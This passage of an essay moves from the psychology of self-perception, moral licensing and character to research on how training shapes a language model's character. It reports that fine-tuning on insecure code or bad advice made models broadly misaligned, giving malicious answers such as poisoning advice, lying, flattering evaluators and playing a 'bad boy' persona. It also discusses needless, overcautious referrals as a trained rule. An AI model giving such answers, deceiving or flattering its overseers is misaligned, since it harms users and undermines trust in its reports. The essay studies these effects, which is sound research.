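An example with invented numbers shows how this produces both patterns. Assume that helping is so easy on a fifth of occasions that anyone would do it, and impossible on another fifth. On the remaining, ordinary occasions, people who care are glad to help and people who don't would rather stay at home. People who care then help 80 percent of the time and others 20 percent, so helping quadruples the odds that Ben cares, and declining divides them by 4. Suppose that Ben in fact cares very little, and let *k* be 5 for him on an ordinary Saturday and *s* be 10.

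| Ben's belief that he cares | If he helps | If he declines | Value of the difference to him | Choice on an ordinary Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 4.4 | Declines |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 6.0 | Helps |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 4.4 | Declines |
| 94% | 98% | 80% | 1.8 | Declines |

Evidence changes a belief most when the belief is uncertain, so an act is worth most to Ben when he thinks there is about an even chance that he cares. If he starts at 20 percent, he would ordinarily decline to help. But if he has just helped on an easy Saturday and forgotten that it was easy, his estimate is 50 percent and he will help again, which is consistency. If he starts at 50 percent, he would ordinarily help, but a good deed beforehand raises his estimate to 80 percent and he stays at home, which is licensing. Declining then lowers his estimate to 50 percent, so over a run of ordinary Saturdays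 he will alternate between helping and staying at home.

People who care about the food bank volunteer there every ordinary Saturday, whatever they believe about themselves. The only people who stop once they feel sure they are good are those who were helping in order to believe it.

The example assumes that Ben's later self is naive and takes his acts at face value. Bodner and Prelec also considered an agent who realizes that he may have helped only to feel good about himself, and who discounts the act accordingly. This weakens the motive without removing it. With the same numbers, a Ben who discounts his acts this way and whose belief is at 50 percent helps on about 18 percent of ordinary Saturdays. If he does help, his belief rises only to 72 percent and he then helps on about 4 percent of Saturdays, so he still licenses himself, but from a much lower starting rate than the naive Ben.

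Some direct evidence suggests that people care what their good deeds show about them. *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior* describes two field experiments in which people could buy a product that came with a donation to charity. When the donation was large, people reported feeling less good about themselves if the product was also discounted. A discount gives people a selfish reason to buy, or an external justification, which makes buying weaker evidence of generosity.

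The problem with the model is that it can accommodate almost any result. It doesn't even clearly support Gneezy and colleagues' claim about costly acts, because an act costly enough to multiply the odds by 16 would take Ben from 20 percent to 80 percent, where he declines. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs about themselves before the first act and show that the same act has opposite effects on the doubtful and the secure. Rotella and colleagues' results are a further problem. In the model, a person's later self is her audience, so licensing should also occur when she is alone, but it seems to vanish then. Much the same arithmetic would work if Ben were trying to impress his neighbors.

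### Seminarians in a hurry

Around the turn of the century, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris raised a different objection, that people have far less general character than people suppose. Doris, whose book *Lack of Character* appeared in 2002, called the traits he doubted "global traits". Someone with global compassion would act compassionately in most situations that called for it, even when it was inconvenient. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. If they are right, Aristotle's learners are practicing for something that hardly anyone acquires, and a person who infers from her good deeds that she is compassionate is mistaken.

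The objection that conduct depends on situations relies heavily on social psychology. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson reported an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had to walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those who were just on time and 10 percent of those who were late. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

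Half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and Darley and Batson reported that this made no significant difference to whether they helped. Greenwald objected in 1975 that 53 percent of these students had helped, against 29 percent of those with a different topic. With so few participants, the experiment could not rule out a substantial effect. It gives better evidence that hurry affects helping than that a person's thoughts and values have no effect. The questionnaires asked about religion rather than compassion. A student who rushed past may also have been torn between helping the man in the doorway and reaching the people waiting for his talk.

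Another study they often cite has held up less well. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, then had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of people leaving the booths. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. An attempt to repeat the experiment two years later found no such difference, and later studies of found dimes gave mixed results.

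In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed some well-known situational effects as correlations, the measure used for the effects of personality. Critics of traits had complained that a trait rarely correlates with a particular act at more than about 0.3 or 0.4. The effect of hurry on the seminarians came to 0.39, and the effect of $1 rather than $20 in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to 0.36. If correlations of this size show that traits hardly matter, they also show that situations hardly matter.

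### Averages, rare virtue and narrow traits

The most direct evidence about character comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in class, at home and in games. A child who cheated on one test was only slightly more likely to cheat on a different kind of test. The average correlation between tests of honesty was about 0.23.

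Psychologists such as Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is like a single question in an exam. Luck and circumstance affect each one, but they tend to cancel out over many. If the tests correlate at *r* on average, then the correlation between a child's average over *n* tests and her average over another *n* should be

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If two single tests of honesty correlate at *r* = 0.23 on average, the expected correlation between averages over two sets of tests is 0.73 with nine tests in each set and 0.90 with thirty. So it is very hard to predict whether a child will cheat on a given afternoon, but much easier to predict which children will cheat more over a school year. William Fleeson found the same pattern in adults in 2001, when he asked people several times a day how they were behaving. Each person's behavior varied widely from hour to hour, but their averages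 were highly stable.

This is a good reply to the claim that people have no general traits, though Harman and Doris can fairly answer that it doesn't defend virtue as Aristotle described it. A man who returns four wallets in five is more honest than most, but his honesty is not firm and unchangeable. Stable averages also don't show that acts produced the trait. People may differ in honesty because of their genes or years spent among the same friends and temptations.

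In 2019, Nathan Hudson and colleagues tested the claim about practice more directly. For 15 weeks, 377 students who wanted to change their personalities could take on weekly challenges, such as starting a conversation with a stranger. Those who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted, while accepting challenges without completing them did not help. However, the students rated their own personalities, so the results could reflect the change in self-concept that Bem would predict rather than a change in disposition. The students also decided how many challenges to complete, and those who were already changing may have found them easier.

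Defenders of Aristotle often reply that experiments on ordinary people cannot refute him, because he thought full virtue was rare. One of the late seminarians did stop, which is consistent with this view. The reply protects Aristotle's theory but concedes that decades of ordinary good conduct usually produce something less than virtue. Doris also thinks that virtue is less useful as an ideal if it is rare, because most people would do better to avoid tempting situations than to trust their characters. Someone who wants to stay faithful to his wife, for instance, might decline dinner with an attractive colleague instead of counting on his self-control. An Aristotelian could reply that choosing situations sensibly is part of practical wisdom.

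Doris accepts that people have narrow traits. In Hartshorne and May's data, copying from an answer key on one test correlated at about 0.70 with copying on another, but at only about 0.29 with adding to one's score afterwards. On this view, practice forms dispositions, but they are as specific as the practice. A person who becomes honest about tax returns or brave in rough seas may still lie at home.

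Narrow traits may be more coherent than they look. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright reported on children they had observed for six weeks at a summer camp. Some were reliably aggressive when other children teased them but not when adults warned them, and others showed the reverse. An observer who only counted fights might have given two very different children the same score. The pattern probably depended on what each situation meant to the child. If so, a trait could broaden as a person learns to see that situations which look different call for the same response. Sherman and Sorabji thought this was a large part of moral training.

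### Habits that stay where people formed them

Research on habits supports Doris's picture of narrow dispositions, because a habit links a response to a particular setting. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and two colleagues gave moviegoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, though they said it tasted bad. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a meeting room, they ate much less of the stale popcorn. Eating with the non-dominant hand also disrupted the habit, even in the theater.

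Wood and two other colleagues had found something similar in 2005 among students who transferred to a new university. The students kept their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television if the settings for these activities were similar at both universities. If the setting changed, whether they continued depended on their intentions.

A self-concept could help a habit survive a move, because people take their beliefs about themselves with them. A student who thinks of herself as a runner has a reason to look for a new route, whereas one who ran only because the track was next to her dormitory may stop. But Verplanken and Sui found that some habits have little connection with a person's sense of identity, so those habits lack this support. In their study, people whose habits felt more like part of their true selves also tended to have higher self-esteem and a more integrated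 sense of self. The study was correlational, and a person with a settled view of herself may just be better at choosing habits that suit it.

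## Three views of what training does to a language model's character

People's habits tend to stay in the settings where they formed. But training a language model on one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Some researchers think this happens because training examples are evidence about the character the model plays. Others think that a broad change to the network is easier to learn than a narrow one, and that no self is involved. Some philosophers and psychologists accept that training changes a model's dispositions but deny that the result is character in Aristotle's sense.

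### Training as evidence about a character

Askell and colleagues take the first view when they explain why Anthropic mostly prefers good judgment to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. But rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, and a model may learn something unwanted from following them. They write that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is".

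Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. Claude might conclude from following the rule that it puts protecting itself ahead of helping the person it is talking to. They call this their current understanding, offer the example as a risk, and cite no experiment on such a rule. The main evidence for their view comes from models trained on much worse behavior than excessive caution.

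The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out a month after the constitution appeared, offers a theoretical reason for the warning. For a training example with input *x* and reply *y*, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the example will make the Assistant, the character whose replies the network writes in a chat, more like that sort of character. For instance, a developer might train a model to keep its instructions confidential by claiming not to know them. A character who says this is lying, so Marks and colleagues expect the model to become more likely to lie in general. They would instead train it to say that it can't share the instructions.

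The theory also covers cases unrelated to good or bad behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. On this theory, the two are connected because the same sort of person would say both.

On this view, the network is distinct from the Assistant, as a novelist is distinct from her hero. Bem held that people with weak inner cues are in the same position as an outside observer. Here the network is an outside observer, learning about a character that it will then have to play.

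### What a needless referral implies

The odds formula helps to show when the rule about professional help would be risky. Suppose the Assistant either mainly protects itself or mainly cares about the person, and the odds that it mainly protects itself start at 1 to 99. (All the numbers here are invented.) In one training example, a man who hasn't slept for a week says he has begun to think about suicide. A caring character would recommend professional help with probability 0.95 and a self-protecting one with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the referral is almost no evidence of which character is speaking.

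In another example, a woman who already has a therapist wants help wording an apology to her sister. A caring character might tell her to consult a professional 10 percent of the time and a self-protecting one 80 percent, which gives a ratio of 8. Three needless referrals like this multiply the odds of a self-protecting character by 512, raising its probability from 1 percent to about 84 percent. Three referrals like the one in the first example leave it at about 1 percent.

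However, other characters would also send the woman to a professional. A volunteer on a telephone helpline may do it because her manager told her to, not to protect herself. Adding a character who simply follows instructions changes the result.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of a needless referral | Probability after three needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the person | 90% | 0.10 | 1% |
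| Follows its instructions | 9% | 0.95 | 93% |
| Protects itself | 1% | 0.80 | 6% |

The same three replies are now mainly evidence of obedience. The constitution's prediction therefore depends on which kind of speaker was initially more probable under the network, which can't be determined from the example alone. Obedience could also generalize badly, since a model that has learned to follow pointless instructions might follow harmful ones too.

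The calculation also treats every referral as independent evidence, although a single company policy produced them all. Training may not correct for this.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects came out in February 2025. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and several colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers 20 percent of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, and 5.9 percent of the time to a larger set. It told someone who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. GPT-4o without this training almost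 never gave such answers.

Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They also trained a model on the same requests with secure code in the replies, and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model showed no misalignment. Models that saw only 500 different examples of insecure code showed little misalignment. Broad misalignment also did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea.

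All this fits the persona selection model. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's program is unlikely to be kind in other respects, but someone who writes insecure code on request may just be helping with a class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) extended the experiment at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write good and bad replies to thousands of requests in nine fields, including law, health, car maintenance and mathematics, and then fine-tuned other copies of GPT-4o on them. Every set of bad replies produced broad misalignment on 44 test questions, and none of the good sets did. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. One possible explanation is that a subtle error suggests an intention to deceive, while an absurd one suggests a joke. The scoring may also explain part of the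 difference, because models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers, which the grader set aside as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues then used a tool that breaks the network's internal activity down into about two million features, and picked out those that had risen most after the bad training. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. When they raised it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they lowered it in misaligned models, the bad behavior subsided. Marks and colleagues point out that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the network had already learned from stories and other text, but weaker evidence that what it draws on is a character, because the feature could be responding to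 a nasty tone or harmful content in those quotations.

The effect has since appeared in many models, though its size depends heavily on the training data and the test questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 percent after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, from deception to sycophancy. Where they trained models on good replies to the same prompts, they found almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had worsened.

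A defender of the persona selection model can reasonably say that different training data select different characters, such as a swindler or a bully. But pre-training text contains so many kinds of people that almost any mixture of faults will match one of them, so the theory can be tested only by using it to predict the mixture in advance.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to a rule about referrals. When Wang and colleagues trained on errors written by people, instead of by a model for the experiment, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand. Needless referrals are milder than either kind of error, and might change a model's character a little or too little to notice.

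### How much of a model is its character

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely the persona selection model describes a chatbot. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has aims that may be quite alien, and it plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those aims.

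A third view, between these two, is that a network may learn when to switch characters. For example, a network might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the network would mislead people even though neither character lies.

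The same could happen with the rule about professional help. A network might learn to use a stiff, cautious speaker for emotional topics and leave the usual Assistant unchanged. The rule would then make those conversations worse without changing how the model behaves in other conversations.

A test by Marks and colleagues counts against the simplest version of their own theory, in which training only revises the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give Claude a probability problem, which it tends to prefer. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the same network before post-training usually gave the two outcomes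 about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

They also think the theory could become less useful as developers do more post-training. Networks that learn chess only from wins and losses pursue goals very effectively without any training on text about people, so training a language model on enough rewards could produce goals that don't belong to any character. They had not seen this happen during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

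### A broad change is easier to learn

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and several colleagues explained emergent misalignment in 2025 without appealing to a self. They found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice while behaving well elsewhere if training also penalizes it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learns to behave badly on other subjects too. Limiting the bad behavior to medical advice required a larger change to the weights to fit the examples equally well, and small random disturbances disrupted the resulting model more.

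A toy example shows why training might prefer the broad version. Suppose that a network has two settings that make its medical advice more harmful. One, *g*, makes its answers more harmful on every subject, and the other, *m*, affects medicine only. Let the harmfulness of its medical advice be *ag* + *bm*, where *a* and *b* are the effects of one unit of change in each setting. Training starts with both settings at zero and always moves in the direction that improves the fit fastest, which means changing *g* and *m* in the ratio *a* to *b*. By the time the medical advice is as bad as the examples, the proportion of the harm that comes from *g*, and therefore shows up on every other subject, is

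$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the proportion is 90 percent. The network could have fitted the examples by changing *m* alone, but the total change would have had to be about three times as large.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for training runs that fitted the narrow examples at least as well but left the model better behaved in general. They found no strong exceptions. This would be expected if a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one, although a different search might have found some. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* suggests that different kinds of bad advice push models in a similar direction. It collected pairs of good and bad answers from a model trained on bad medical advice, and found that models trained on bad finance and sports advice had also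 shifted toward the bad answer in nearly every pair.

Another explanation that doesn't involve a self is that the bad training merely removes earlier safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* compares safety training to a superego added to a text predictor, and proposes that fine-tuning broke it. If so, models that never had safety training should already show the same general misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave bad answers in a few areas, such as to users in distress, but showed no general misalignment until they trained it on bad advice. Betley's team compared their model with "jailbroken" models, which were trained not to refuse harmful requests, and found that theirs gave malicious replies to innocent questions far more often.

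OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal features become less active after the bad training, and that reactivating them can realign a misaligned model. For many of these features, though, suppressing them in the original model caused only limited misalignment. The loss of good features therefore seems to be part of the explanation for misalignment, but probably not all of it.

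The simplicity account also doesn't explain why a general turn toward harm should be the easy route for training to take, or why a model trained on old bird names should drift toward the 19th century in particular. In the toy example, it doesn't explain why *a* is large. Marks and colleagues answer that pre-training has already taught the network to play harmful people and Victorian ones, and that reusing a known character is simpler than building a new pattern of behavior. So both accounts can be right. They differ on whether the broad change is in how the network represents the *Assistant* or only in what it tends to write.

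Domingues and colleagues think nobody can yet decide among the explanations, because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods. Some findings may also reflect accidents of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad replies differed in length. After they matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

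### Dispositions without character

Both accounts so far concern how behavior spreads. They don't settle whether anything training produces counts as character, even if it spreads widely and lasts.

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued in 2022 that robots with artificial intelligence cannot literally be virtuous, because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. All three requirements come directly from Aristotle's account of virtue. The claim that they lack practical wisdom is the easiest to dispute, now that language models give sensible advice about situations that are new to them. Whether a model feels anything is far harder to establish.

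Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models contain representations of emotions and that these affect what the models do. These representations become character, in Zare's sense, only in an agent that has something at stake, a continuous history and an integrated model of itself.

An agent has something at stake only if it depends on conditions it can't ignore. A robot whose battery is nearly empty will stop, whereas a language model can read that its battery is nearly empty and then read the opposite in the next line. Zare allows that software could meet this condition without a body, for instance if it had limited computing time that really ran out.

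Continuity requires past events to become part of the agent's own history and change its expectations and commitments. A chatbot that looks up notes on earlier conversations lacks continuity if the notes are only more text to read. Lastly, the self-model has to connect that history with lasting values. Zare cites one study in which models' expressed values became less stable as conversations grew longer, and another in which researchers strengthened and weakened character traits by altering internal activity. Zare concludes that a persona is "a controllable parameter rather than a self-maintaining commitment".

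The second of these findings proves less than Zare suggests. Alcohol and brain injuries can also change how irritable or reckless a person is, but nobody concludes from this that the person had no character before.

Zare's demand for a remembered history is also stricter than habituation seems to require. Leo could forget all his practice and still want to share. A model in training is similar, because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the earlier ones, so the effects of practice accumulate without any record of it. Zare has a better case about regret and gratitude, since nobody can regret an act without some sense of having done it.

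Aristotle's demand that character be firm is harder for present models to meet. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 good examples. Even if accidents of the data made some recoveries look too quick, a disposition that comes and goes with a short course of training isn't what Aristotle meant by a firm and unchangeable state. (One could say the same of most people if they were as easy to retrain.)

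Zare does not deny that reinforcement learning changes a model's dispositions, sometimes for the better, but worries about what the training signal rewards. A model that learns to please its evaluators may learn to flatter them, much as Leo might learn to share only when someone is watching. Evaluators also cannot tell from a model's good test answers whether it has virtue or what Aristotle called self-control, a comparison Zare also draws.

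Zare therefore proposes disturbing a model's internal state for some time, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to responding well when nothing in the prompt reminds it how. Researchers would compare it with a model that gives the same answers but acquired them differently, for example from a prompt. If both recover equally well, the test doesn't distinguish them. Recovery alone wouldn't show virtue, because a vicious disposition can be just as stable.

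Anyone who accepts Zare's argument still has to explain why narrow training has broad effects, and could adopt either of the other two views to do so. The argument matters most for what developers may claim. They could fairly say that training had made a model reliably considerate without saying that it had made the model kind.

### Who does the inferring

In self-perception theory, Ana decides what she is like by watching what she does. For a language model, it is less clear who draws the conclusion, because there are several candidates.

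One is the training process itself. Marks and colleagues discuss a strong version of their view on which fine-tuning works like Bayes' theorem, raising the weight of any hypothesis that predicted the reply and lowering the weight of the others. A little calculus shows how this could happen without anyone reasoning. Suppose that a network predicts replies by averaging over a list of characters, and gives character *k* the weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. An adjustable score *z<sub>k</sub>* sets the weight through the usual formula

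$$w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If training raises the probability of a reply *y* by the steepest route, it changes each score in proportion to

$$P(k \mid y) - w_k$$

The slope for each character's score is the character's probability after seeing the reply minus its probability before. Training follows this slope, so it moves each score in the same direction that Bayes' theorem moves the probability. In the first example about referrals, one needless referral raises the probability of the self-protecting character from 1 percent to 7.5 percent, so training raises that character's score and lowers the caring character's.

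Real networks don't contain a neat list of characters, and Marks and colleagues think the strong version of this view probably goes too far. Training can also change the characters themselves. For example, the caring character might remain but start referring everyone to a therapist.

Another candidate is the network as it learns. The knowledge that people who sabotage code tend to be unkind is in the network's weights, not in the training software, and it determines which traits change together. Some of this process is visible in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After Wang and colleagues rewarded such a model for insecure code or bad advice, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or some other character that was not ChatGPT. This doesn't show that the model had concluded it was bad and acted accordingly, because the same change that produced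 the bad answers could equally have produced these remarks.

The last candidate is the finished model as it reads its own earlier replies in a conversation. This case matches Bem's theory most closely, because the model can observe behavior it has already produced. Its effect is also the least lasting, since the weights stay the same.

Whose behavior the model learns from also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the "acts" are usually someone else's. GPT-4o did not write the insecure code that Betley's team trained it on, and Wang and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4o to write the bad advice used in their experiments. According to Anthropic, Claude writes example conversations and replies that fit the constitution, and ranks possible replies, for use in training future versions. The later model then learns from a predecessor's behavior as if it were its own.

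Only reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it has produced itself. Wang and colleagues used it to answer the objection that the bad replies in earlier experiments might have carried a great deal of information about the bad model or prompt that produced them. A reward carries much less information because it is only a number. Their models still became broadly misaligned when rewarded for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it. The effect was stronger in models without safety training, but supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that a model's starting character matters more when it has to produce the replies itself.

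Rewards also work differently in training than in Bem's theory, where people discount what they were paid to do as evidence of their own attitudes. A model in training normally has no access to the reward, and the reward is what makes the act more likely to recur.

### Where the views disagree

If networks infer what speakers are like from what they say, a model should also make this inference about itself from its own words within a conversation. It would then follow three evasive answers with a fourth, and perhaps become evasive about other things too. The simplicity account concerns changes to the weights, so it doesn't cover this effect. Zare would not count the effect as character if it disappeared when the conversation ended.

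The constitution's warning also assumes that training on behavior changes a model's view of itself, and that this view then affects what the model does. On the simplicity account, a model might describe itself as worse after bad training only because the training changed everything it writes, including its self-descriptions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change the model's view of itself and see whether its behavior also changes.

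The views also differ over whether an excuse for an act should change what a model learns from it. It should on the evidence view, because a good reason for a bad reply makes the reply weaker evidence of the speaker's character. If how broadly training changes the model depends only on which change is easiest to learn, an excuse should limit the change only when it makes a narrower one easier to learn.

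Finally, it is unclear whether models learn character from actions or from the reasons for them. Zare thinks a well-behaved model must also represent why its behavior is right. If training is evidence about a character, a stated reason is valuable because it can show whether the speaker recommended a therapist out of concern, obedience or fear of blame. On the simplicity account, reasons are more text for the network to fit and matter only if they change which solution is easiest to find.

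## Do language models draw conclusions from their own words within a conversation?

If a language model treats its earlier replies in a conversation as evidence of what it thinks, it is doing what Bem's man did when he concluded that he liked brown bread because he ate so much of it. Experimenters can test this without training the model, and they can run the same conversation hundreds of times with one sentence changed, which they can't do with a human participant.

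Praise in a text makes more praise likely, whoever wrote it. For Bem's account to apply, it must also matter that the model wrote the words itself and that nobody made it write them.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the induced-compliance experiment for GPT-4o. They told the model that they were collecting essays presenting Vladimir Putin as a good or a bad leader. They said it was free to write either kind, but that they already had a few against him and needed more in his favor. In other runs they said they needed more against him, or asked for an essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

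After GPT-4o had written about 600 words, the researchers told it that the next task was unrelated. They asked it to disregard the essay, draw on its broad knowledge, and rate Putin on four seven-point scales covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

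The first study had 50 runs of each kind. Favorable essays raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations compared with the runs about the normal distribution, and hostile ones lowered them by 1.8. The second study had 900 runs. In half of them the researchers removed the choice and wrote, for example, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

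| Essay | Under orders | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | -0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | -0.91 | -1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was 3.2 within-group standard deviations when the model was ordered to write its essay and 4.2 when it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues point out that experiments on people never produce effects this large. But repeated runs of one model vary far less than students do, so the same shift on the scale equals more standard deviations. In scale points, Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) puts the gap between the two essays at 1.5 for Putin's leadership and 2 for his effect on Russia, which is still large for a model that had just been told to ignore the essay.

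Lehr and colleagues had predicted that having a choice would not affect a machine. When it did affect GPT-4o, they concluded that the model has a "functional analog" of a human self, reasoning that being free to choose can matter only if someone is doing the choosing. They did not conclude that the model is conscious or feels dissonance, and they thought it was most likely mimicking people.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and so gave itself better arguments. To test this, another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays about Putin on four qualities, including clarity and how favorable they were. Allowing for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice, which makes this explanation less likely, although four ratings could miss a difference that mattered. A stricter test would be to paste essays written by choice into conversations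 where the model had been ordered to write one, and the reverse.

About three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of Putin after favorable and hostile essays appeared even when it was told which essay to write, a condition in which both Bem and Festinger would expect little change. Dissonance theory also has trouble explaining the effect of the hostile essays. If GPT-4o's usual opinion of Putin is low, an essay against him agreed with that opinion and created no dissonance to resolve, yet the ratings still fell. The researchers asked GPT-4o only about Putin, not about itself, so their evidence for a self comes entirely from the extra quarter of the gap that appeared when it was given a choice of essay.

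### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the ratings follow the slant of whatever essay is in the conversation. They repeated the first study three times, using the chat website, then OpenAI's programming interface, then a single block of text with each part labelled by author. In some runs, the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings moved with the essay every time, including when the user had supplied it.

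This is strong evidence against the idea that most of the shift depends on self-perception, because people shouldn't infer their own opinions from an essay that someone else handed them. The result doesn't explain the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test. They mention that small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and the two sets of prompts differed in more than choice. One set included information about which essays the researchers were short of, and the other included the words "I insist".

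Cummins and colleagues also argue that the "context window" isn't a rival explanation, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context. That is true, but everything people do depends on their brains, and psychologists can still ask whether a person discounts what she said under orders.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said that their new data invalidated this evidence. They also denied treating GPT-4o as a person, since they had claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. Settling the matter would require data that vary authorship and choice together, because that is where Bem's theory and the simpler explanation predict different results.

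| Essay in the conversation | If only its slant matters | If Bem is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, freely chosen | Ratings shift | Ratings shift |
| The model's own, under orders | The same shift | Little shift |
| Supplied by the user | The same shift | No shift |
| Forged, but presented as the model's free choice | The same shift | The same shift as for its own |

In at least one other setting, the stated author of an answer does affect how a model treats it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model was less willing to change its earlier answer to a question when it could see that answer than when the answer was hidden. When the researchers attributed the earlier answer to a different model of similar size, the model changed its mind about equally often whether it could see the answer (33 percent of the time) or not (31 percent).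 But standing by an answer doesn't require inferring an attitude from it, and the model may have learned to do so from its training text, in which people often defend their own answers.

### A choice effect from the textbooks

The effect of choice is also the part of the human experiment that Vaidis and colleagues failed to find in 39 laboratories. Lehr and colleagues call GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice humanlike, and their preprint supports the comparison with two works from the 1960s and Pauer and colleagues' disputed reanalysis of the replication. (One of the preprint's authors is Eddie Harmon-Jones, who has criticized the replication himself.)

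If students who write these essays don't respond to choice, GPT-4o can't have learned the effect from how such students behave. It could have learned it from psychologists, who have described the effect in papers and textbooks for sixty years. The prompts followed their standard wording. A model trained on textbooks has processed many statements that people come to believe what they freely choose to write, although Lehr told Harvard that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language".

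Imitation of the textbooks doesn't explain all the results. Textbooks also teach that people who write an essay under orders hardly change their minds, but GPT-4o's ratings changed a great deal when it wrote under orders. If GPT-4o was imitating the textbooks, the imitation must have added to a general effect of the essay's slant on its ratings.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the effect from the way people ordinarily read each other. Someone who volunteers praise for a politician is more likely to praise him again than someone who was told to, and learning this pattern would help a network predict what writers say next. The model would then be inferring views from behavior, like Bem's outside observer, and would not need a drive toward consistency. This explanation fits the numbers rather well, since people who read the essays about Castro also inferred a good deal about the writers'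 views from essays written under orders.

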